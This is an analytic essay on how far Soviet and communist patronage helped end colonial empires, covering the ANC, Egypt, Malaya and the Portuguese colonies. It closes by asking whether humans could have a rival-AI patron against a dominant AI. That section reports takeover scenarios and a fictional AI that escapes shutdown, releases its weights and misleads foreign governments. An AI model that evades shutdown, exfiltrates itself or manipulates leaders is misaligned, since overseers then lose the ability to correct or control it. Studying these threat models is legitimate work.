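Prosecutors at the Rivonia Trial said communists completely dominated the ANC. Nelson Mandela, MK's first commander, denied this and denied belonging to the South African Communist Party (SACP). After his death in 2013, the SACP announced he had been a member of its central committee.

The party had only 450 to 500 members in 1961, but its general secretary, Moses Kotane, told Moscow that November that every major policy decision in the ANC and its allied organizations either came from the party's central committee or had its approval. The party wrote in a memorandum from about the end of 1962 that five of MK's six national leaders were party members and that it directed MK's strategy. Myburgh infers from these papers that the party had an "absolutely dominant" role in starting the armed struggle. The papers are weaker evidence than he allows,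 because the party was asking Moscow for help and had good reason to exaggerate its power. However, the membership of MK's command is well established from other sources.

The order of events also suggests that the party led the move to armed struggle. In December 1960 its members held a secret conference in Johannesburg, attended by Mandela and another ANC leader, Walter Sisulu. According to Herbstein (2012), reviewing Stephen Ellis's *External Mission*, nobody opposed armed struggle, though Kotane wondered whether they were ready. One member then burned the resolution in front of the delegates. The ANC's executive did not debate the question until June 1961. Ellis (2011), in *The genesis of the ANC's armed struggle in South Africa 1948-1961*, stresses that the party decided first, after consulting Mao in person, and he later described MK as essentially the party's creation.

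Stevens (2019), in *The turn to sabotage by the Congress movement in South Africa*, finds this account less convincing than Paul Landau's, which credits a group of African communists inside the ANC's leadership rather than the party as a whole. Stevens argues that these men, who had discouraged violence throughout the 1950s, changed their minds in 1960 and 1961 because their own supporters were moving towards violence ahead of them. One group in Durban was collecting bush knives to attack people in the city centre, and the Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), a breakaway from the ANC, might have won over such recruits. Mandela told his colleagues that the ANC could stay on top only by taking the lead. When Kotane resisted, Mandela compared him to the Cuban communists, who had waited for the right conditions while Castro acted and won.

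Moscow played a small part in the South Africans' turn to armed struggle. In November 1961 Boris Ponomarev, the head of the International Department, drafted a reply to them that accepted armed struggle but insisted that political work among the masses was decisive. Archive papers cited by Shubin indicate that the reply reached them only after MK's first bombings on 16 December. Neither Moscow nor Beijing suggested MK's unusual method of bombing empty government buildings. When an MK member in China asked about sabotage in 1962, an official told him that the Chinese had no experience of it in cities.

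Ellis is right that communists took the lead, but they were South African communists, and several were also ANC leaders. Moscow had once controlled their party much more directly. In 1928 the Comintern made it campaign for an "independent native republic" despite fierce opposition from members, and in 1935 it abruptly cancelled the slogan. Historians have found nothing similar after 1960. Tambo led the ANC until 1991, and there is no sign that Moscow tried to replace him.

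Filatova argues that Moscow did not need to dictate, because the leaders on both sides already thought alike. The SACP copied passages on national democracy from the 1960 Moscow conference into its 1962 programme, and the ANC adopted similar ideas in 1969. The SACP also publicly supported the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979. Because of this loyalty, China dropped the ANC and backed the PAC, according to South African History Online's *Relations between Russia and South Africa*. No known Soviet order explains the South Africans' choices. Soviet influence worked through persuasion and gratitude, which are harder to measure than obedience and may have lasted longer.

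### Egypt sends the advisers home

A government with its own territory and army could defy Moscow more openly than an exiled movement. After Israel defeated Egypt in 1967, the Soviet Union rebuilt the Egyptian army and sent its own troops to help run Egypt's air defences. Anwar Sadat, who became president in 1970, wanted more advanced weapons to recover the Sinai peninsula from Israel, but Soviet leaders were seeking better relations with Washington and withheld some of these weapons.

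In July 1972 Sadat told the Soviet ambassador that Soviet military personnel had to leave. A Soviet diplomat informed the Yugoslav Embassy in Cairo (1972) that all the Soviet military experts had stopped work on 17 July. Time's *Sadat expels 1,000 Soviets* puts the number who left at about 17,000. The CIA (1972) observed that Soviet propaganda quickly tried to present the departure as favorably as possible.

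Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, in History News Network's *Fake history* (2017), argue that the 1972 expulsion of Soviet advisers was a deception, and that many advisers stayed on and helped Egypt prepare for its attack on Israel in October 1973. Egypt fought that war with Soviet weapons, so the break was less complete than it looked. But Sadat cancelled Egypt's friendship treaty with Moscow in 1976 and expelled the Soviet ambassador in 1981. Although the Soviet Union could delay his weapons, it had no way to stop him from changing sides once the United States was willing to take its place. The ANC had no alternative backer of this kind for most of its exile.

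### The costs that remained

The movements that had fought Portugal with Soviet arms allowed no other parties after taking power in Guinea-Bissau, Angola and Mozambique. In 1977 the MPLA and FRELIMO both declared themselves Marxist-Leninist parties. One-party rule was common across Africa, however, including in pro-Western Malawi and Zaire. Soviet aid therefore helps to explain which party ruled in these three countries, but not why it was the only legal one. The aid also left each ruling party with an army that had developed within it, so opponents had little chance of removing a government except by force, as soldiers did in Guinea-Bissau in 1980. All three countries legalized opposition parties in the early 1990s.

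Eastern European training also shaped the movements' security services. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, trained the ANC's security staff, according to the publisher's summary of Ellis's *External Mission*. In the 1980s ANC guards tortured suspected spies and mutineers in camps in Angola, as the ANC's commissions of inquiry confirmed in 1992 and 1993. SWAPO held hundreds of its members in pits near the Angolan town of Lubango. East Germans also helped build Mozambique's security service, which could send people to re-education camps without trial.

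The foreign instructors were only one cause. South African agents did infiltrate the ANC, and as early as 1965 a cadet in Odessa said he knew of traitors training there. But the states that taught the movements to hunt for spies let no court or newspaper question their security police, and the movements had few checks of their own in exile.

The movements took on debts later, once they had become governments and bought weapons on credit. Angola owed Russia about $5 billion by 1996, when Russia cancelled most of the debt. Egypt suspended its military repayments in 1977. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had written off $23 billion owed by African countries, so the lender eventually bore much of the cost.

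Filatova sees possible traces of Soviet influence in the ANC after 1994, such as its dislike of independent media and its urge to centralize, but admits no one can prove the connection. Zimbabwe's ruling party went much further in this direction, though its main patron had been China.

### Was the Soviet Union itself an empire?

Critics questioned the Soviet Union's right to condemn colonialism. Russian armies had conquered Central Asia in the nineteenth century, and the Bolsheviks kept it. Stalin annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, after agreeing with Hitler on how to divide Eastern Europe. In November 1956, while Moscow was denouncing the attack on Egypt, Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary in which about 2,500 Hungarians died. When a Philippine delegate told the UN in 1960 that the peoples of Eastern Europe had also lost their freedom, Khrushchev called him a lackey of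 American imperialism.

Soviet officials replied that Central Asians were full citizens, with their own republics and a constitutional right to secede. They pointed to schools, clinics and factories, and the gains in literacy and health were real. But no republic could use its right to leave until the Soviet state was collapsing, and Stalin's farm policy had caused a famine in Kazakhstan that killed about 1.5 million people. Soviet leaders said they had entered Hungary and Afghanistan at the request of those countries' governments, but in Afghanistan Soviet troops began by killing the president, Hafizullah Amin.

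In December 1960 the UN General Assembly described a colony as a territory geographically separate from the country that ruled it and ethnically or culturally distinct from it. This definition helped Moscow because it covered Angola but not Uzbekistan. Many new African states had reason to accept such a narrow definition, because they had minorities that might want to secede.

African leaders usually answered from their own experience. Mandela told the court at his trial that for decades communists had been the only political group in South Africa prepared to treat Africans as equals. Western governments offered the movements much less. A British Foreign Office circular, quoted by Shubin, allowed diplomats to speak to southern African leaders they met on neutral ground, but barred them from offering assistance or inviting the leaders home. This explains why Africans accepted Soviet help,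 but it does not answer the charge. The Soviet Union was ruling its neighbours by force while it helped more distant peoples escape other rulers.

In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the UN General Assembly voted 104 to 18 for the withdrawal of foreign troops. Most African states voted in favour, but Angola and Mozambique voted against and Guinea-Bissau abstained. All three had won independence with Soviet weapons. Angola and Mozambique faced hostile neighbours and still needed Soviet arms for their defence, while Guinea-Bissau was at peace. Shared ideology may explain some of the difference, but the votes suggest that a government's current need for protection mattered more than its gratitude for past help.

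### The patron leaves

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less abroad and improve relations with the United States. Anatolii Adamishin, his deputy foreign minister for Africa, recalls in *The White Sun of Angola* that officials wanted to base policy on "current realities" rather than ideology. The change became visible in 1988, during the talks on Angola and Namibia.

Different parts of the Soviet government changed their approach to the ANC at different speeds. From 1988, the ANC's Operation Vula secretly sent senior members back into South Africa to build an underground network. Soviet officials helped with disguises and cover stories. Mac Maharaj, who led the network, was said to be in a Soviet hospital, and his colleague Siphiwe Nyanda on a long military course. Yet when Tambo visited Moscow in March 1989, he could see only Gorbachev's deputy.

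Late that year Vladimir Tikhomirov, a researcher at Moscow's Africa institute, wrote that Soviet academics and politicians no longer regarded the ANC and SACP as the only "true representative" of South Africans. *Post-1989 Cold War Diplomatic Shifts in Southern Africa* (Scarnecchia, 2019), drawing on American embassy reports, describes how ANC representatives responded before he visited South Africa in 1990. They warned him to expect protest meetings and said they could not guarantee his safety.

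South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, legalized the ANC and the SACP on 2 February 1990 and released Mandela nine days later. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met de Klerk in March. Moscow invited Mandela in Gorbachev's name, but Gorbachev never received him. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his memoirs, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Ramaphosa’s tribute to former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev*, that Gorbachev doubted that arming the ANC was helping South Africa but had no time to stop it. Gerrit Olivier, then Pretoria's envoy in Moscow, says that Gorbachev suspended the deliveries, but Filatova says they continued until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

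Shubin, who headed the International Department's Africa section in those last years, regards the retreat as a betrayal and calls the men who then ran Russia's foreign policy "renegades and sell-outs". Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, opened full relations with Pretoria in February 1992 and welcomed de Klerk to the Kremlin that May, and the ANC had to close its Moscow office. Scarnecchia's documents suggest that Soviet diplomats had more ordinary motives. They wanted a stable region and cooperation with Washington, and one Moscow specialist asked the Americans about joint ventures in southern African minerals. Even so, Shubin's anger is not unreasonable, since by his account Gorbachev had kept promising Tambo support.

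The ANC managed without Soviet support. By 1990 it needed voters and campaign money more than weapons, and it had a mass following at home through trade unions and community organizations. India and several African countries were willing to train its soldiers. Shubin thinks the Soviet collapse made de Klerk's government more stubborn in negotiations, but it did not stop the talks. In April 1994 the ANC won almost 63 per cent of the vote.

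The ANC's policies after 1991 are mixed evidence on whether Moscow had controlled it. The ANC gave up large-scale nationalization, but foreign investors and South African business were pressing it to do so, and Soviet officials had advised it not to rush into socialism. It still described its aim as a "national democratic revolution" long after Soviet theorists had lost faith in the idea. It also kept its alliance with the SACP, so Soviet money had evidently not been the only thing holding the alliance together. In July 1991 Mandela told Shubin that without Soviet support "we would not be where we are now", but he did not visit Moscow until 1999, the year he left office.

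## How much did communist support contribute to the end of the colonial empires?

Communist states changed the course of some anticolonial wars by providing arms, training and sometimes troops. This direct effect was large in some of about ten territories and absent almost everywhere else. Fear of communism affected many more colonies, hastening independence in some and delaying it in others. Colonial governments that feared communism might give up a territory sooner, but Cold War rivalry prolonged colonial rule when Western governments feared who would take over or needed the colonial power as an ally.

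### Which colonies had communist arms?

The table covers the main wars in which communist governments armed a liberation movement, and six colonies where they did not.

| Colony | Independent | War? | Communist help before independence | Who took power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1947 | No | None for the main nationalist party | Elected nationalists, after partition |
| Indonesia | 1949 | Yes | Soviet diplomacy, no arms | Non-communist nationalists |
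| Vietnam | 1954 | Yes | Chinese arms, training and advisers | Communists in the north only |
| Ghana | 1957 | No | None of importance | Elected nationalists |
| Malaya | 1957 | Yes, a communist revolt | No significant foreign arms | Elected anticommunists |
| Nigeria | 1960 | No | None of importance | Elected nationalists |
| Algeria | 1962 | Yes | Chinese, Soviet and Czechoslovak arms | The FLN |
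| Kenya | 1963 | Yes, a revolt from 1952 | None for the rebels; later, money for some politicians | Elected nationalists |
| Guinea-Bissau | 1974 | Yes | Soviet, Czechoslovak and Cuban aid | The PAIGC |
| Mozambique | 1975 | Yes | Soviet and Chinese arms | FRELIMO |
| Angola | 1975 | Yes | Soviet arms and Cuban troops | The MPLA, after fighting its rivals |
| Zimbabwe | 1980 | Yes | Chinese arms for ZANU, Soviet arms for ZAPU | ZANU, by election |
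| Namibia | 1990 | Yes | Soviet arms, with Cuban troops in Angola | SWAPO, by election |

In seven of these thirteen colonies, the party that took power had received communist arms. But the table includes nearly all the colonies where this happened and only a few of the rest. More than 80 former colonies have become independent since 1945. Communist governments had armed independence movements in only about ten of them, including Laos, Cambodia and Cape Verde, which are not in the table. Those ten had very roughly 50 million people in 1945, about an eighth of British India's population.

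Kenya and Malaya show that a colonial power could win a war and still leave. Britain had broken the Mau Mau revolt in Kenya by 1956, using mass detention and more than a thousand hangings, but Kenya became independent seven years later. The Mau Mau fighters had no foreign supplier and made many of their guns themselves.

These counts don't measure the indirect effect. If a government gave up a colony because it feared a communist-backed war, there would be no war and no communist arms to record. Nigeria's row would look the same whether or not British ministers worried about Moscow. Evidence of the indirect effect has to come from what ministers and officials wrote, and from when they acted.

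### Did outside support make rebels stronger?

Political scientists have tried to measure the direct effect across many wars at once. In *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) studied 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004. They sorted the wars by the weapons each side used in the first year, and compared those that began during the Cold War with those that began after it.

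| Type of war | Began 1944–1990 | Began 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: the state has artillery and armour, the rebels only light weapons | 67 (66%) | 12 (26%) |
| Conventional: both sides have heavy weapons | 28 (28%) | 22 (48%) |
| Symmetric non-conventional: neither side has heavy weapons | 6 (6%) | 12 (26%) |
| Total | 101 | 46 |

Irregular war, the kind most liberation movements fought, was thus much more common during the Cold War than afterwards. Kalyvas and Balcells still found this difference after allowing for national income, mountainous terrain and ethnic conflict. They estimated that the probability of a civil war being irregular fell from 66 to 27 per cent after 1990. They put the probability at 84 per cent if the rebels had a Marxist programme and 46 per cent if they did not.

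They explain this by arguing that the superpowers strengthened both governments and rebels, but that the rebels gained more. Groups that would once have been too weak to fight could now sustain a guerrilla war. The Soviet Union and its allies gave them weapons and training, and Marxism gave their leaders confidence that they could win. Mao and his imitators had also developed a method of building a disciplined party in the countryside before attacking the state's main forces.

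The argument fits the PAIGC well, but the data can say little about decolonization:

- The sample consists of wars inside the territory of a recognized state, with more than 1,000 deaths. Most colonial wars fit this definition badly, and colonies that became independent peacefully do not appear at all.
- The statistical tests do not measure how much aid each group received. They use the date of the war and the rebels' ideology as substitutes.
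- Coding weapons in the first year misses later deliveries. On this rule the war in Guinea-Bissau would count as irregular because of the light weapons of 1963, and the missiles of 1973 would make no difference.
- The tests concern how rebels fought, not whether they won. In related work, the same two researchers found that governments were more likely to win irregular wars than the other types.

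*Rage Against the Machines* (2009), a study by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson that includes colonial wars, found that states won about 80 per cent of their wars against insurgents from 1800 to the First World War, but only about 40 per cent afterwards. Rebels did better with outside support, but Lyall and Wilson attribute most of the decline to motorized armies, which lost touch with the villagers whose information they needed. Some of the causes of colonial armies' difficulties therefore predate Soviet military aid.

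A Marxist programme did not make victory more likely either. Between 1944 and 2016, Marxist rebels fought longer and deadlier civil wars than other rebels but won no more often. One plausible reason is that they frightened governments into reforming and led other countries to help those governments. France received such help in Indochina.

### Did fear of communism hasten independence?

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, gave the best-known statement of the indirect effect in a speech to South Africa's parliament in Cape Town on 3 February 1960. He said that a "wind of change" was blowing through Africa and that governments had to accept the growth of national consciousness there as a fact (Macmillan, 1960). He then asked whether the "uncommitted peoples" of Asia and Africa would turn to the East or the West. He called this "a struggle for the minds of men", in which military strength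 counted for less than the example each side set.

Macmillan's 1960 "Wind of Change" speech is weaker evidence of British motives than it looks. He was addressing South Africa's white parliament, which hated communism, so a warning about communism was the argument most likely to persuade it. In *Macmillan, Verwoerd, and the 1960 'Wind of Change' Speech*, Dubow (2011) argues that his message was far more conciliatory than people usually assume. By then Ghana was already independent, and Britain had agreed that Nigeria would become independent that October.

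In private, British officials were less sure that leaving quickly would keep communists out. *Africa: The Next Ten Years*, a 1959 paper for ministers, warned that African opinion might turn towards the Soviet Union if Western governments seemed reluctant to grant independence, but also that moving too fast could leave large areas open to communist influence.

The timing suggests that events in Africa changed British minds. In January 1959 the colonial secretary and the East African governors were thinking of independence in about 1970 for Tanganyika and about 1975 for Kenya, but Tanganyika became independent in 1961 and Kenya in 1963. In March 1959 guards at Hola, a detention camp in Kenya, beat eleven prisoners to death. In July an official inquiry described Nyasaland (now Malawi) as a police state. In January 1960 Belgium decided to leave the Congo within six months. Iain Macleod, who became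 colonial secretary in October 1959, later agreed that he had deliberately sped up independence, and said that any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed.

Macleod's fear of bloodshed may have been partly a fear of communism, since ministers knew that rebels could now turn to Moscow or Beijing for weapons. But Britain had ample reason to expect African revolts even without Soviet or Chinese help. Fear of communism was probably a secondary argument that helped ministers defend withdrawal to doubtful Conservatives and to Washington. It may have brought independence forward by a few years in parts of Africa. It explains very little about Britain's departure from India, which resulted from British debts, a naval mutiny, growing violence between Hindus and Muslims, and a mass party that Britain could no longer control.

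The French case is stronger in one respect, because France had lost a war to a communist-armed movement. Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister who signed the Geneva agreements in July 1954, flew to Tunisia ten days later and promised it self-government. Tunisia and Morocco were independent by March 1956. That same month Gaston Defferre, the minister for overseas territories, asked parliament for powers to create elected governments in French Africa, arguing that France must act before events forced it to. Chinese military aid at Dien Bien Phu probably also helped colonies that China had never armed. But France was also freeing troops for Algeria, where it sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers instead of making a similar offer.

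French officials also cared who would inherit power. The African Democratic Rally, the largest party in French West Africa, was allied with the French Communists in the late 1940s, and the authorities jailed many of its members. Its leader, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, broke with the Communists in 1950. The government then began to work with him, and by 1956 he was a minister in Paris. In Cameroon, France banned the radical Union of the Peoples of Cameroon in 1955, fought its guerrillas, and handed power to its opponents in 1960.

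### Where the Cold War delayed independence

British Guiana, a small colony in South America, would probably have gained independence several years earlier if a more conservative party had been in the lead. In April 1953 voters there elected a party led by Cheddi Jagan, a Marxist. Britain sent troops, removed his government after 133 days in office and suspended the constitution. Jagan won again in 1961. The Kennedy administration then urged Britain to delay independence, and Britain introduced a new voting system that helped his opponents take office in 1964. The colony became independent as Guyana in 1966.

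Far more people died because of the delay in Indochina. The United States provided roughly $2.6 billion for the French war between 1950 and 1954, and by the last year it was paying more than three-quarters of the cost. According to *Accommodating and Confronting the Portuguese Dictatorship within NATO, 1970-1974*, NATO officially endorsed the French effort in 1952, which caused an uproar in Denmark. France had fought for more than three years without large-scale American aid, but it could hardly have kept fighting on the same scale until 1954 with only its own money. After the French left, Washington went on to back a separate state in the south.

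The United States treated Indonesia very differently. The nationalists there had crushed the communist rising at Madiun, and American pressure helped drive the Dutch out.

#### Malaya

Britain's war in Malaya was partly another example of these delays and partly a case in which fear of communism hastened independence. The Malayan Communist Party's army peaked at about 8,000 fighters in 1951, three years into its revolt. Most of its weapons were captured or left over from the Second World War. Malaya had no border with a communist country, so China could not supply the rebels as easily as it supplied the Viet Minh.

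British and Commonwealth troops fought the communist guerrillas in Malaya with the help of tens of thousands of police. From 1950 the authorities moved about half a million rural people, mostly Chinese, into guarded "New Villages" to cut the guerrillas off from food and recruits. They detained thousands of suspects without trial and deported many to China. By the mid-1950s the rebels were too weak to threaten the government.

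Britain used the emergency to remove the radical left from politics, but not to prolong its own rule. In 1950 British officials in the region were thinking of self-government in about fifteen years. They came to believe that promising independence would win over people whom the army could not. In July 1955 an alliance of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties under Tunku Abdul Rahman, a Malay prince, won 51 of the 52 elected seats. That December he met the communist leader, Chin Peng, who refused to surrender but said his party would stop fighting if elected ministers controlled the army and police. The Tunku used this offer in London to argue for a quick transfer of power, and Malaya became independent on 31 August 1957.

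The communists in Malaya helped to bring independence forward, but their opponents benefited from it. British firms kept their rubber estates and tin mines, and British troops stayed on under a defence treaty.

Fear of communism gave colonial governments a reason to leave early when reliable anticommunists were ready to take over, as in Malaya, because voters or fighters might otherwise turn to someone more radical. But when communists or their allies might win, the same fear was a reason to stay, or to find another successor before leaving.

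### Portugal and the Azores

Neither consideration persuaded Portugal, which refused to hand its colonies to anyone. Telepneva counts the Cold War among the reasons Portuguese rule in Africa lasted so long. It helped Portugal mainly through an American air base at Lajes, in the Azores. The Kennedy administration's retreat over the colonies shows how the base helped.

Kennedy began by opposing Portuguese rule. In December 1960, before he took office, his study group on Africa called it "intolerable" and thought that American silence did more harm than any short-term military advantage could justify. On 7 March 1961 the American ambassador told Salazar that Portugal must move its colonies towards self-determination on a realistic timetable, and offered economic aid. According to Rodrigues's *About-Face*, Salazar answered that the Russians were attacking Portugal through Africa and that the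 Americans were playing their game.

Later that month, after an uprising in Angola, the United States voted with the Soviet Union for a Security Council resolution calling for reforms there. The resolution failed, with five countries in favour and six abstaining, including Britain and France. A crowd of 15,000 to 20,000 stoned the American embassy in Lisbon, and Salazar refused a request for a radar station on Madeira. Kennedy persisted at first. In July he approved a plan, recorded in the State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 60*, to send an envoy to demand far-reaching reforms from Salazar and to consult Britain and France about joint pressure. In August his administration announced a new policy on arms for Portugal.

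But American rights to use the base in peacetime were due to expire on 31 December 1962. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, Dean Rusk warned that the prospects for renewal were not encouraging, because Portugal saw American support for self-determination as a threat to its vital interests. In another memorandum, he reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had studied alternatives to the base. From mid-1962 the administration softened its position on Africa. Two weeks before his death, Kennedy told Portugal's foreign minister that he could not be expected to reverse his policy in less than two years, though Rodrigues observes that he had already reversed it.

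Salazar did not renew the agreement even then. He let the Americans stay from day to day, so they could never be sure of keeping the base and had a continuing reason not to offend him. The two governments did not sign a new agreement until December 1971. Washington was also wary of offending Salazar because it wanted a united NATO during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and because France and Britain lobbied for caution.

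By the early 1970s, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted NATO to confront Portugal over its African wars. *Accommodating and Confronting the Portuguese Dictatorship within NATO, 1970-1974* describes how the United States, Britain, France and West Germany prevented this. These four countries had trade and military interests in Portugal, and they feared that action against one dictatorship would lead to action against Greece and Turkey, which guarded NATO's southeastern flank. They also wanted no distraction from their negotiations with the Soviet Union, so Portugal benefited from improved superpower relations as well as from Cold War hostility.

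The United States did not fully support Portugal, since it still restricted the use of some American weapons in Africa. Steady American pressure also might not have worked. The Netherlands had depended on American reconstruction aid in 1949, but Salazar had turned down the aid Kennedy offered. His foreign minister believed that no Portuguese government could survive the loss of the colonies.

The Lajes base eventually did the dictatorship some harm. In October 1973 Portugal let the United States use it to fly weapons to Israel, and Arab states stopped selling Portugal oil. Higher prices and economic uncertainty added to the unrest in the months before the coup of April 1974.

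### The Portuguese colonies without Soviet arms

If the Soviet Union had sent no weapons and trained no fighters for the wars in Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique and Angola, the independence movements could still have received help from China, Cuba, Czechoslovakia and friendly African states. Historians disagree about what ended Portuguese rule, so their arguments lead to different conclusions about what would have happened without Soviet aid.

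Telepneva holds that only the Soviet Union could supply weapons that could change the outcome of these wars. Without Soviet aid, she argues, the PAIGC would have kept fighting but would have lacked the rockets and missiles that put the Portuguese garrisons under pressure. Shubin, who also regards Soviet aid as essential, would presumably expect a longer war too. Those who think the Strela-2 missiles had only a brief effect would expect less difference, at least in the last year.

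The Portuguese historian António José Telo argues that the dictatorship fell because it no longer fitted the international system. Western Europe had given up its colonies and was building a common market, in which Portugal's economic future increasingly lay. If Telo is right, the regime would have collapsed at about the same time with or without Soviet missiles. But Portugal was less isolated than he suggests. It still belonged to NATO and the main Western economic organizations, and it signed a trade agreement with the European Economic Community in 1972.

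Westad and Gleijeses have written mainly about Angola, and their work bears more on who took power there than on when Portugal left. Westad stresses how foreign intervention widened local conflicts, which suggests that the war in Angola would have been shorter or smaller without Soviet arms. Gleijeses shows that Castro made his own decision to send troops, so Cuba might have sent them anyway, but they would have found it much harder to hold Luanda without Soviet rocket launchers.

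The result would also have differed from colony to colony:

- In Guinea-Bissau, Czechoslovak arms had helped the PAIGC to recruit before the war began, so there would still have been a war. It would probably have remained a stalemate, with fewer Portuguese officers convinced that they were losing.
- In Mozambique, FRELIMO would have relied on Chinese small arms, as it largely did in the 1960s. The war might have spread more slowly after 1972, when the first Soviet rocket launchers arrived.
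- In Angola, the war against Portugal would have changed least before 1974, because the MPLA was already weak and divided. The change would have come in 1975, when the FNLA would probably have driven it from the capital.

The main uncertainty is whether the coup in Lisbon would have happened when it did without Soviet arms. By 1973 Portugal had about 150,000 troops in Africa, including many Africans, and conscripts commonly served there for two years. Many young men emigrated to avoid this. Without Soviet arms, these burdens would have been lighter but would not have disappeared, and officers would have had the same complaints about promotion. Portugal would most likely still have left, but some years later, with the longest delay in Guinea-Bissau. It might also have had time to choose its successors, as Britain did in Malaya and as Spínola had wanted to do in Guinea-Bissau.

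A counterfactual that removes Soviet weapons but keeps the American need for the Azores base removes only one side of the Cold War. Without the Cold War, the United States would have needed the base much less, and Kennedy would have had little reason to abandon his 1961 policy of pressing Portugal over its colonies. The movements would have had fewer guns, but Portugal's allies would have protected it less. Whether the colonies would have been freed sooner depends on how long Salazar could have resisted steady American pressure, which Washington applied for little more than a year.

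## Would people facing a dominant AI have a comparable patron?

Some writers worry that an AI system or group of systems could gain power over people as European colonizers once did. Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors* compares AI to the Spanish ships approaching the Aztecs, with all of humanity in the Aztecs' position.

Colonized peoples who found a patron after 1945 had four advantages. The Soviet Union was strong enough that no colonial power could stop it from helping them. It wanted to weaken the Western alliance, and their wars served that aim. Host states such as Guinea let weapons pass through their territory. The great powers seldom settled colonial questions with each other at the movements' expense, although the Viet Minh's patrons pressed it to make concessions at Geneva in 1954.

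The works on AI cited below do not draw on the history of Soviet aid. Applying these four conditions to AI is therefore an untested inference from that history.

### Berlin and Adwa

Rivalry between strong powers does not by itself give weaker peoples a patron. In the early 1880s Britain, France, Germany, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium were competing for African territory. In November 1884 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, opened a conference of fourteen governments in Berlin, to which he invited no African ruler. By February 1885 the delegates had agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and on a rule that any government taking new territory on the African coast had to notify the others and establish real authority there.

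The delegates gave the rival European governments a way to expand without fighting each other, though those governments fixed most of Africa's borders later in separate treaties. In 1890 the powers also agreed in Brussels to restrict sales of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent.

Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, had bought rifles and cannon from competing Europeans. Italy itself supplied many of them, because it hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. France, which did not want Italy to dominate the region, let weapons in through its port at Djibouti. On 1 March 1896, near Adwa, Menelik's army of roughly 100,000 routed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000, and Italy recognized Ethiopian independence that October.

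Menelik's luck depended on disagreements among his suppliers, which his successors could not count on. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed on which parts of Ethiopia each had an interest in. In 1935, as Italy prepared to invade again, Britain and France stopped arms sales to both sides, which mainly hurt Ethiopia because Italy made its own weapons. Italy occupied the country the following year.

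| Condition | Most of Africa, 1880s | Ethiopia, 1896 | Guinea-Bissau, 1963–74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second strong power | Several | France, among others | The Soviet Union |
| A reason to weaken the first | Yes, but taking land was more attractive | France wanted to limit Italy | Portugal belonged to NATO |
| A route for supplies | Coastal trade, restricted from 1890 | Djibouti | Conakry |
| No deal at the client's expense | Failed | Held until 1906 | Held |

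### Would a second AI be strong enough?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems that surpass people within a few years. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

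Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that if the strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could protect buildings against engineered diseases. He suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce the spread of an airborne disease about 18-fold. People would still suffer badly in a biological war, but an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing.

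Buterin accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thinks six months would probably be too long a lead, because AI would be improving so quickly by then. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI, meaning one that pursued the goals people intended. He doubts this would happen, because he expects the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month gap might not matter, because even a very capable AI would need years to build the factories and machines for a takeover. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree mainly about how quickly an AI could turn a lead in research into physical power.

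The gap might also open suddenly. An 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin describes a worst case in which one developer finds a much better algorithm, or a way to increase computing power a hundredfold, and uses that advantage to find the next improvements before anyone else. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. If AI were speeding up the leading developer's research, rivals might never have time to catch up.

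In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, shared the lead in public models. The best models that anyone could download were Chinese and some months behind. Public models may be a poor guide to the real gaps, however, because developers can use new models internally before releasing them.

### Would it have a reason to help?

The novelist David Brin expects competition between AIs to protect people. Brin (2026), in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, points out that societies already restrain powerful people by setting rivals against each other, as when lawyers argue opposite sides of a case, and he thinks AIs could hold one another accountable in the same way. In an excerpt published as Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, he imagines people looking up at many great minds that compete vigorously but under civil rules.

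The rules of courts and markets hold because someone enforces them. Brin's comparison works best while human institutions can still punish an AI that breaks the law. The Soviet Union was under no such rules, and it helped colonized peoples because it gained from their wars.

A rival AI might gain from an alliance with people too. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, a commenter called GideonF suggested that one AI could use human resources to defeat two others and receive 80 per cent of everything within humanity's future reach in return. That could be better for it than a three-way split with the other AIs. Lukas Finnveden agreed that this was possible but doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

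People's help would also become less valuable to an AI patron over time. Liberation movements could give Moscow fighters, friendly governments and votes at the United Nations. People could give an AI data centres, electricity, factories and legal permission to use them. An AI that lacked these things would have a strong reason to bargain, but it might need nothing from its human allies once it had its own robots and power stations.

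### Could people trust the supplies?

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) contains the closest fictional parallel to Cold War patronage. In this scenario, the United States shuts down an AI called Agent-4 after finding signs that it is working against people. But Agent-4 has already escaped, and it releases its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that any government with enough computers can run it. It then tells leaders in several dozen countries that the Americans shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance.

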